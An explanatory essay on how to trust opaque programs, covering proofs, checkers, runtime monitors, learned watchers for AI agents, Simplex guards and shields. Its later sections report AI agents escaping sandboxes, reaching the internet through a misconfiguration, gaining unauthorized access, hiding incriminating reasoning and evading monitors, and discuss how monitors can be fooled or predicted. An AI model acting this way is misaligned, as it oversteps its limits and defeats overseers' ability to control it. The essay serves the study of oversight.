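# Trusting the decisions of opaque programs: watcher programs, proofs, track records and their limits

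## Trusting a program whose reasoning cannot be read

An opaque program is one whose users cannot tell why it produced a given output. They can see that a chess program moved a knight, a lender's software refused a loan or a car braked, but not how the program reached that decision. Mistakes by some of these programs can lose people money or kill them, so the people who depend on them need a reason to trust outputs they cannot explain. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several such reasons, but they disagree about what kind of evidence is available.

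### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley distinguishes three reasons why programs are opaque, as reported in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2016). A company or a government may keep an algorithm secret. The public may lack the training to understand it. Or its scale may make it opaque even to its own makers, which can happen when it uses machine learning or when many programmers worked on the code.

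A court can order the owner of a secret program to disclose it, and a buyer without technical training can hire an expert. Neither remedy helps much when a program is opaque because of its scale. A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers, and an engineer can have all of them and still be unable to say why the network chose one chess move over another. Most of the argument about trust concerns programs of this kind.

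### Accuracy, trust and warranted trust

Accuracy is a fact about a program: how often its outputs are right. Trust is a fact about a person. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build their definition of it from sociology. A person trusts a program when she believes that it will keep to some contract ("classify these scans correctly", say, or "do not discriminate by race") and accepts that she will suffer if it does not. If nothing is at stake for her, there is no trust to speak of. (Some formal work uses a thinner notion, on which to trust a system is simply to assume that it is accurate.)

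Trust is warranted, on their account, when it is caused by the program's ability to keep the contract. An experimenter could test this by measuring how much people trust the program, making the program worse or better, and measuring again. If trust does not change, something else was causing it. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, but a user who trusts the model because of the interface would go on trusting it after someone had swapped in a bad one. A person can therefore place unwarranted trust in an excellent program, in which case it is only by luck that the program deserves it.

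Jacovi and colleagues also argue that a user wants to know when a model will be right, not just its average accuracy. If a credit-scoring model is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but its errors fall mostly on one group of applicants, a loan officer who knows which group can rely on it for everyone else.

A program can be accurate without being trusted, as self-driving cars show. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined crashes from 2021 through 2024 involving Waymo's driverless taxis. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that over roughly 50 million miles, the taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind that people normally report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% rarer, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less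 often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The comparison somewhat favors the taxis, since they kept to slower streets. In Austin, where they had driven little, their rate was slightly worse than the human one. The overall record is still good, but when the motoring association AAA surveyed American drivers in early 2025, only 13% said they would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and six in ten said they were afraid to, Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. Those drivers were not necessarily being unreasonable, because the question covered self-driving vehicles in general and the institute published its study only in 2026.

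The best example of trust without correctness is TimSort, a program for sorting lists that Tim Peters wrote for the programming language Python in 2002. It later became the default in Java and Android too, and de Gouw and de Boer, two computer scientists at the Dutch research institute CWI, put the number of computers, phones and cloud services that use it well into the billions. They also found that certain lists could make it crash. Any programmer could read the code, so TimSort was not opaque even in Burrell's last sense, yet the error stayed in it for over a decade. Long use was real evidence that TimSort worked on ordinary lists, so trust was warranted there, but it was not warranted for the contract "works on every list".

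### Testing, proving, checking and watching

Sorting is a good example for showing what kinds of evidence exist, because everyone agrees on what a sorting program should do. A specification is an exact statement of what counts as a correct or permitted output. For sorting, it has two parts: the output must contain the same items as the input, and no item may be larger than the one after it. Both parts are necessary. Given 7, 3, 9, a program that returned 3, 3, 9 would produce an ordered list but lose the 7.

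*Testing* means running the program on sample inputs and comparing the results with the specification. It takes little effort and finds many errors, but as Edsger Dijkstra remarked, "Testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence" (quoted in Lampson, 2021, *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*). Bau (2017) points out in *In Code We Trust?* that a thousand bits of input allow 2^1000 different cases, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. A list of 32 ordinary whole numbers already takes up more than a thousand bits. One list that crashed the Java version of TimSort had about 67 million entries in a very particular arrangement, which a tester would be unlikely to try by chance.

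*Proving* means showing by mathematical argument, before anyone uses the program, that it meets the specification on every input. This method exposed the TimSort error. TimSort cuts a list into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It records the lengths of the unmerged runs in a small table, where each length is supposed to be greater than the sum of the next two. If that rule holds, the lengths grow so fast from the end of the table backwards that a short table is enough for any list. But the program checked the rule only on the last three entries. Suppose the table reads 120, 80, 25, 20, 30. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45, 30. It then stops because 80 is greater than 45 + 30. It doesn't check the 120, which is now smaller than 80 + 45. If enough of these violations occur, the table overflows.

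De Gouw and de Boer found the error because they could not complete their proof. They fixed the program by making it check the last four entries, and proved that the fixed version keeps the rule. The proof took more than two million inference steps, thousands of which needed human input. Python's developers adopted this fix, but Java's kept the old procedure and enlarged the table. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018) found another error in Java's correction, in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*.

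A proof also covers only what its specification covers, and it doesn't extend to the system the program runs on. Lampson observes that nobody can prove a specification itself right, because there is no further standard to judge it against.

*Checking* examines one output for one input, without examining the program. A checker can confirm that a list is in order by reading it once. Confirming that nothing is missing is about as hard as sorting the list again, unless the sorting program supplies extra information. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes how it can do this. Along with the output 3, 7, 9, the program supplies the note 2, 1, 3, meaning that these items were second, first and third in the input. The checker looks up each position, confirms that the item matches, and marks the position as used so that the program cannot use it twice. The work grows only in proportion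 to the length of the list. Such extra output is called a certificate, and a false one does no harm because the checker rejects it. The same checker, which is 14 lines long in this case and has itself been proved correct, works for any sorting program that supplies the note, including one that nobody understands. A successful check shows that the program sorted this list correctly, but doesn't guarantee that it will sort the next one correctly.

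*Watching* means following a program while it runs. Computer scientists call the formal version runtime verification. Its central tool is the monitor, which *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines as a device that reads the record of a run so far and gives a verdict. In that account, a monitor needs at least three possible verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For the property "never writes outside the list", the verdict becomes false as soon as the program writes outside the list. Until the run ends, a clean record is only inconclusive, since the next step could still break the rule. A monitor needs no model of the program's internals, so it can check a black box if the relevant behaviour is visible from outside. It can also raise an alarm early. A monitor that could read TimSort's table and tested TimSort's rule on every entry would have reported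 a violation at 120, 80, 45, 30, before any crash.

Watching a program as it runs is useful even after a proof. Leucker notes that a verified program may still misbehave because the compiler that translated it has bugs or its surroundings differ from what the proof assumed.

### When the program decides

Trusting a program whose reasoning cannot be read is harder once the program chooses an action. A chess program and a program that decides whether a car should brake fail in different ways.

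A small program can instantly check whether a chess move is legal, but legality gives almost no assurance that the move is good, because giving away the queen is usually legal. A better specification is that the move must not worsen the game value, which is the result of the position (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. This specification is as precise as the one for sorting, but applying it requires knowing the game value, which in general means working through the replies, and the replies to those, until the game ends. In most positions this takes far more computation than is feasible, so nobody can test the move against the specification.

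With the car, the trouble starts a step earlier, with writing the specification. Whether a car has followed the rule "Brake when there would otherwise be a collision" depends on what the pedestrian would have done next, which nobody finds out once the car has braked. "Never hit anything" is exact, but a parked car satisfies it. Lampson points out that code that does nothing meets every requirement of the form "nothing bad happens", so a specification must also state what the program has to get done. For a car in traffic, avoiding collisions and making progress conflict at every junction.

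The evidence is therefore weaker. Test results cover only the situations tested, and Bau adds that a sample is a fair guide only while the world stays the same. Streets change, and opponents certainly do. A proof can cover only the part of the task that someone has managed to specify. Anything that monitors the program must judge whether a decision was good, whereas the sorting checker could check directly whether the output was correct.

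A watcher is any separate program that observes and judges another program's decisions as it makes them. The watcher's *miss rate* is the share of bad decisions that it lets through, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good decisions that it flags. Suppose a chess program plays 1,000 moves, of which 20 are blunders, and the watcher flags 15 of the blunders and 49 of the 980 sound moves. Its miss rate is 5 in 20, or 25%, and its false alarm rate is 49 in 980, or 5%. Even with a false alarm rate of 5%, more than three quarters of the watcher's 64 flags are wrong, because sound moves far outnumber blunders. If blunders were rarer and both rates stayed the same, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

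For the car, a miss is a failure to brake that the watcher allows, and a false alarm is a needless intervention, such as a sudden stop on a clear road with a lorry close behind. Automatic emergency braking, which watches a human driver instead of a program, already has this problem. Etzioni and Etzioni cite consumer complaints about frequent false alarms and sudden stops that endanger other cars. Making a given watcher more cautious usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

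### Four proposals

One proposal is to have a second AI watch the first, as with Etzioni and Etzioni's "AI Guardians". Another uses a deliberately simple watcher, with a few fixed rules and the power to replace a decision with a safe one. Etzioni and Etzioni offer the comparison of a household circuit breaker, which is far cruder than the wiring it protects. A third requires the opaque program to supply a proof with each answer, so that a small trusted checker can test the answer and nobody has to trust the program. The last relies on the program's measured record. *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) formalizes this approach by counting a program as trustworthy if, over enough runs, its output frequencies stay within a set distance of those people expect.

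The proposals differ on whether anyone can check a single decision. If someone can, it is hard to improve on certificates. Otherwise, a record over many decisions may be the best evidence available, though it is weak evidence about the next one. A second AI used as a watcher may make the same mistakes as the program it watches, and would then approve exactly the decisions it was meant to stop. It is also unclear whether a watcher can judge a system more capable than itself, though the circuit breaker suggests that a simple watcher is enough for some dangers. Any watcher is also a program that somebody has to trust, so it remains an open question who checks it and whether it can ever give a guarantee.

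## The case for a second AI that watches the first

In 2016 Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist, and Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed dividing AI into two classes of program. Operational programs would do jobs such as driving cars and granting loans. Oversight programs, which they named AI Guardians, would examine the operational programs and correct them when necessary. "AI needs to be guided by AI," they wrote in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*. They wanted the guardians to leave operational programs enough latitude to learn from experience. But they thought every operational program needs some boundaries, and they doubted that people could enforce those boundaries without help.

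### Why people cannot do the watching alone

In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) argue for a second AI partly because operational programs keep learning after release. A self-driving car that detects other drivers speeding may start to speed too, and nobody can follow such changes as they happen. They therefore reject testing a car once, certifying it and releasing it. The programs are also opaque, so an inspector who looked inside one would learn little. And they make a great many choices on their own, sometimes against their programmers' guidelines.

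*Keeping AI Legal* describes an imaginary lawsuit in which Black applicants sue a bank because its lending program refuses them more often than white applicants with similar credit scores. The bank replies that it told the supplier not to use race, or any stand-in for race such as zip code. The court can establish that discrimination happened. But the law punishes deliberate offenses more harshly, so the court also needs to know whether a programmer built the bias in or the program picked it up from the data. An expert witness can't tell, because nobody can read the program and it keeps no record of its steps. Etzioni and Etzioni conclude that the court needs "AI programs to examine AI programs".

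The argument from opacity is weaker than it looks. If no engineer can read a trained network, it doesn't follow that a second network can, and neither article explains how a guardian would do it. What a second program certainly can do is experiment. It could resubmit thousands of old loan applications with only the zip code changed and count how often the answer changed. This would reveal whether the lending program relied on zip code, though not whether anyone had meant it to. The arguments from learning and autonomy are better, because they are really about volume. People are too slow, and there are too few of them, to look at every decision. (Today's language models mostly stay fixed between releases, so continual learning is less of a problem for them than the two authors expected. Their developers do replace them every few months, however.)

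### Five kinds of guardian

The proposal includes five kinds of guardian. An *interrogator* investigates after something has gone wrong. For example, a company that has bought several hundred drones from a manufacturer whose drones keep crashing will want to know whether the cause is sabotage, a design flaw or the AI that flies them. An *auditor* reviews decisions that a program has already made. Hospitals use a system named APACHE to help choose treatments in intensive care, and they have good reason to audit its advice because doctors who fear lawsuits may hesitate to go against it. A *monitor* checks a program as it runs, for example to make sure that a self-driving car has not learned to speed.

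An *enforcer* acts on violations. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer warns the contractor. If the contractor ignores the warnings, the enforcer alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance. An *ethics bot*, by contrast, infers its owner's values from past behaviour and passes them on to the owner's other programs. It might instruct a financial program to invest only in socially responsible companies and to donate every year to the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

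Of these, only the monitor clearly does a watcher's job of judging a program's decisions as the program makes them. The interrogator and the auditor are used after the decisions are made, the enforcer in the example polices a company, and the ethics bot gives instructions.

According to *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, only capable enough that the system can't outwit or short-circuit it. The circuit-breaker comparison illustrates this, since a breaker is crude but reliable, and a person can trip it in an emergency. The comparison fits a monitor that checks a car's speed against the posted limit, because a breaker also compares one quantity with a fixed limit. It fits the drone interrogator less well, because the interrogator has no such quantity to measure. A learning system might also adapt to get around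 its guardian, which household wiring never does to a breaker.

In 2016 all this was a research agenda. One suggestion was to collect examples of legal and ethical dilemmas, label them with the desired outcomes and use them to train the guardians. Developers now train some of their watchers in roughly this way.

### "Watcher networks"

A similar idea appeared in October 2022 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. In *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?*, Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president who helped design the internet's basic protocols, worried that neural networks are brittle and learn from data full of flawed human decisions. He asked how anyone could tell when such a network had made a wrong choice, and suggested that engineers might train independent networks to warn of a mistaken diagnosis or an unfair loan decision before it did harm. These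 "watcher networks" would improve through feedback from human or artificial observers.

Cerf presents the column as speculation, writing that he is no expert on the subject and does not know whether watcher networks are possible. Colleagues at Google had told him about research on uncertainty estimation, in which a network reports how sure it is of its own output. These estimates are useful, but they are not the independent warning he had asked about, because a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Cerf also leaves open where the watcher's feedback would come from. When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so nobody may be able to tell the watcher that the refusal was a mistake. A reader, Jones, wrote in to ask whether having three AIs work independently on the same problem might be feasible, which assumes that they would not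 all make the same mistake.

### How a learned watcher works

A learned watcher is itself a trained model. Developers now often use language models to watch AI agents, programs that carry out a task by issuing commands to a computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail one such watcher for Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, simple rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a second language model decides whether to allow the rest.

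The developer first has to choose which of the user's requests, the agent's actions and the agent's written reasoning to show the watcher. Anthropic shows this watcher only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the agent's own commentary because an agent could persuade the watcher to approve a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the contents of files and web pages that the agent has read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. The watcher therefore lacks some context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the watcher can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

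Other watchers do get the agent's reasoning. Language models often write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and these steps sometimes reveal an aim that the action alone would not. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in July 2025 researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions recommended monitoring these steps, but warned that this visibility might not last. It has already declined in one important model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

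The watcher also needs a standard to judge by, which for a language model can be a set of written instructions. Anthropic's instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules, against such things as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logs and sending internal data outside the company. They also include a short list of exceptions, and the watcher then has to decide whether the user really authorized the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of the code) and the agent starts deleting the copies on the shared server, the watcher should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

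A developer can instead train a watcher on examples that people have labelled good or bad. One kind that takes little compute is the activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers inside the watched model as it runs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) summarizes papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic first and a language model then examines what they flag. Both systems are designed to detect people misusing a model, not a model misbehaving on its own.

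The watcher then returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, or a score. In one review of past sessions, Anthropic had a model grade the harm on a scale from 0 to 10, where overwriting a scratch file was 0, deleting rows from a production database was 7 and leaking a company's entire source code was 10. If the watcher gives scores, someone has to set a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A chess watcher, for example, might score each move between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a blunder. Its operator can run it on a few thousand moves that stronger analysis has already sorted into blunders and sound moves, and count the misses and false alarms at each threshold. A threshold of 0.3 will catch at least as many blunders as 0.7 but will usually flag more sound moves too, so the right choice depends on whether misses or false alarms are worse.

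When the watcher is a language model, the wording of its instructions can do the same job as a threshold. Auto mode has two stages. In the first, the watcher is instructed to lean towards blocking and to answer yes or no to whether to block, without reasoning. If it answers yes, it gets the same material again in the second stage, with instructions to reason carefully. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions.

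Finally, the developer decides what happens when the watcher flags a command. In auto mode, the command does not run. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the matter goes to a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an example from inside the company. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The watcher blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

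### What AI developers do now

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription plans. Its main argument was that users reviewed permission requests poorly. They approved 97% of them, many probably by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a request to run a clearly dangerous command appeared partway through each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the watcher blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was testing its own product. The gap is still large enough to support the Etzionis' claim that people need help, at least with long runs of routine approvals.

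Auto mode judges a command before it runs. Developers also use watchers that check records afterwards, particularly records of agents working inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, describes two. The first covers all of the model's output, including its reasoning, from the most common agent set-ups. The second also covers prompts, but it checks only a quarter of the traffic in which those agents take actions, 0.2% of other tool-using traffic, and anything the first one flags. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report* (2026), lists the same shares four months later, with a newer model behind the second watcher. Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict which traffic goes unwatched.

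OpenAI described a system with four layers on October 29, 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, activation probes come first, and OpenAI sets them to flag too much rather than too little. A random 5% of what the probes pass also goes on for review, which is sensible because it can reveal what the probes miss. A language model then reviews the monitored agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can write and run code to examine the evidence. OpenAI sends its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents straight to the reviewing model.

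This system alerts a person when it finds evidence of a problem that may need intervention. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case from September in which a model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone was reviewing the flag three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the record of an earlier incident, in which its agents had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The September case is better evidence because OpenAI already knew what the replay contained.

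A watcher helps only where it is installed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration left an outside partner's test environment open to the internet. The company had been monitoring its coding agents for months, but for evaluations it had generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterward. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a watcher the company has since built for its own evaluations, which blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

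Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents as potential insider threats, much as a security department treats employees with sensitive access, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees* reports that DeepMind ran a prototype watcher over a million coding tasks, and that most of what the watcher flagged was not malicious.

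The idea is also spreading to companies that use AI but don't build it. The research firm Gartner expects "guardian agents" to make up at least 10 to 15% of the market for AI agents by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Guardian agents*. For now, most of these companies lack the means to monitor their agents. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) points out that a bank would have to store every step its agents take, and that the records are held by several suppliers who don't share them. Monitoring in real time costs even more. The paper cites one set of Anthropic classifiers that can add over 20% to the cost of running a model.

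### When bad decisions are rare

The chess watcher's false alarms outnumbered its catches even though one move in fifty was a blunder. An agent's bad decisions may be far rarer. Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 100 are bad, and the watcher misses 10% of the bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It catches 90 bad decisions, misses 10, and wrongly flags 9,999 good ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,089 flags are correct.

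In general, if *b* is the share of decisions that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is as small as one in ten thousand, lowering the miss rate hardly changes the result. A watcher that missed nothing would add 10 catches but still raise 9,999 false alarms. If the miss rate stayed at 10%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 good decisions, for half of the flags to be real.

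At five minutes each, one person would need about 21 full working weeks to read all 10,089 flags. The larger problem may be that a hundred false alarms in a row would weaken that person's judgment. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more other requests. Srikumar and Nguyen find the same problem in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of the staff in security operations centers report burnout. Anthropic reports that some of its own reviewers also dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

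The usual remedy is to add another automatic stage between the watcher and the human reader. The figures in Anthropic's April document are close to those in the example. Its watchers flagged about 1% of internal traffic, and since nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, the false alarm rate must have been about 1% too. For the watcher that also reads prompts, a second stage discarded 95% of the flags. A summarizing program then picked out the most worrying cases from both watchers, and researchers read roughly 50 a week. To test the second stage, Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a staged attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the stage kept four of them.

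Applied to the million decisions, a second stage like this would cut the false alarms from 9,999 to about 500, but it would also cut the catches from 90 to 72, leaving 28 bad decisions unseen instead of 10. About one flag in eight would be real, and a person could read all the flagged decisions in a little over a week. Five transcripts are far too few to establish how many real cases such a filter discards, but it certainly discards some. Twice, a Claude model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs at Anthropic. The first stage flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through this system, probably because the second stage focused on other kinds of risk.

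False alarms matter less when nobody has to read them and they do little damage. In auto mode, a mistaken refusal usually means only one more attempt, because the agent finds another way to do the task. False alarms matter more in a car, because it can't undo needless braking in traffic.

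## The case for a simple guard that can overrule

Many control engineers would leave the opaque program as it is and add a guard, a simple program that watches it and can overrule its decisions. The guard checks only whether a decision could lead to a disaster that nobody could then prevent, not whether the decision is good. This check is often simple enough that engineers can prove the guard does it correctly.

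Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the small program reads through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

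A driving or flying program is harder to guard, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is the right one. Sha's answer is that a command of unknown quality is safe to carry out if it leaves the system in a state from which a simple controller can recover. The guard rejects any command that might lead out of those states and allows all others. Hospitals face the same problem with pumps that let patients give themselves morphine. Nobody can verify how a patient will use the button, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it.

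### The Simplex architecture

Sha and others developed this arrangement in the 1990s under the name Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command. A simple backup controller works out a safe one. A monitor checks the system's state, such as its position and speed, and predicts whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary. The switching logic then passes on one of the two commands, and the cycle starts again.

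The monitor has to test whether the system is still in the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep it safe from then on. If the monitor waited until the system broke a safety rule, it could be too late to act. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it.

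The proof that Simplex keeps a system safe is short. Suppose the system starts in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup controller can keep it safe. If the untrusted controller's command would keep the system in that region, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over and keeps the system safe. None of this requires assumptions about the untrusted controller, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

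Finding the recoverable region is the difficult part. Engineers can calculate it in advance, but for complicated systems they often have to use a region much smaller than the true one, so the guard intervenes when it doesn't need to. Alternatively, the guard can simulate the backup maneuver at every step and check that it ends somewhere safe. This works better when the surroundings change, but the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

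The system must also have a safe state to fall back to. A car can usually stop, but an airplane can't stop in midair, so its backup controller might fly in a circle clear of obstacles. Without such a fallback, a guard may detect the danger but has nothing to switch to.

Sha adds that faults in the untrusted program must not be able to corrupt the guard or the backup controller, and that the backup must always run in time. His example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller designed for it and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the limits that the simpler controller can handle. Sha argues that the simpler controller can be trusted because airlines had used its control laws for more than 25 years, so even here trust depends partly on a track record.

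### When a braking guard must act

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop from speed *v* with braking *a* is *v*²/2*a*, which gives 400/10 = 40 m. If half a second passes before the brakes take hold, the car travels another 10 m. The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is 50 m away. In general, with a delay of *t* seconds, it must act at a distance of

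*vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

If the guard waits until the obstacle is 40 m away, the car has only 30 m left when the brakes take hold, and it hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The calculation needs only the car's speed, its distance from the obstacle and two constants, so it works regardless of why the driving program has failed to brake.

The 50 m figure assumes that the car holds its speed during the half-second delay. A guard designed not to rely on the driving program should allow for acceleration during that time. At 3 m/s², this raises the distance to about 57 m.

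Wrong constants can cause a larger error. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 90 m to stop. A guard that still acts at 50 m will let it hit the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a dry road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model, and they recommend models that include a range of possible conditions. The engineer could make the guard always assume a wet road, but on a dry road it would then brake 40 m too early.

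### Shields for programs that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more. Learning this way is dangerous when a mistake could be disastrous, such as driving off a cliff. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a guard called a *shield* that restricts the program both during and after training.

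An engineer first writes down a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. The model needs to cover everything that could happen next, but not how likely each outcome is. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the learning program chooses actions and the surroundings respond in the worst way that the model allows. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the program can't be sure of avoiding a marked one, and repeats this until there is nothing more to mark. From any remaining state, the program can obey the rule forever. The shield removes every action that might lead out of this set. (The same kind of calculation would solve chess if chess had few enough positions.)

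One example is a water tank that holds 100 liters. Opening a valve adds between 1 and 2 liters per second, while up to 1 liter per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters with nothing flowing out. The algorithm derived the 93-liter limit itself by planning ahead.

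A shield can either give the program a list of safe actions to choose from or correct the program's choice if it is unsafe. Correction works even on a finished program that nobody can retrain.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated tasks:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid with walls and either bombs or a moving opponent | 2 seconds (bombs), 0.6 seconds (opponent) | No safety violations, and usually faster learning |
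| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | No crashes and faster learning; without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine | Not given | The submarine always surfaced before its oxygen ran out, and performance was unchanged |
| Water tank | Under 1 second | The program reached the best policy much sooner |

Restricting a program can help it learn, because a shielded program wastes less time on disastrous actions. How the shield corrects the program also matters. On the grid with the moving opponent, the robot found the best path only when it gave the shield a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for the ones the shield rejected. When it proposed only one action at a time, it learned a worse path.

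These were small simulations, and on the grids the shield had an exact model of the surroundings. They show that shields can enforce a rule with little overhead when the model is right, but are weak evidence about a real street. If something happens that the model rules out, the algorithm counts this as a win for the program, and the shield then stops forbidding anything. An engineer using a shield on a real machine would want a separate alarm for this case.

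The shield also has to stay on after training, because a program may never learn to avoid unsafe choices if the shield always corrects them.

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their method. Some later researchers have tried to learn the model from experience, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of an action.) Learning the model makes shields possible where nobody can write one by hand, but the shield then depends on how well the data covers the dangerous cases.

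Each time a guard switches to the backup controller unnecessarily, the system loses some performance. Other work tries to reduce this loss. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates the switching logic automatically. It keeps the advanced controller in charge as much as possible while still guaranteeing that the system obeys its safety rules.

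### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence that guards work in practice comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took control and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

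Auto GCAS is a Simplex guard whose untrusted controller is a human pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The F-16 version has only this maneuver, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

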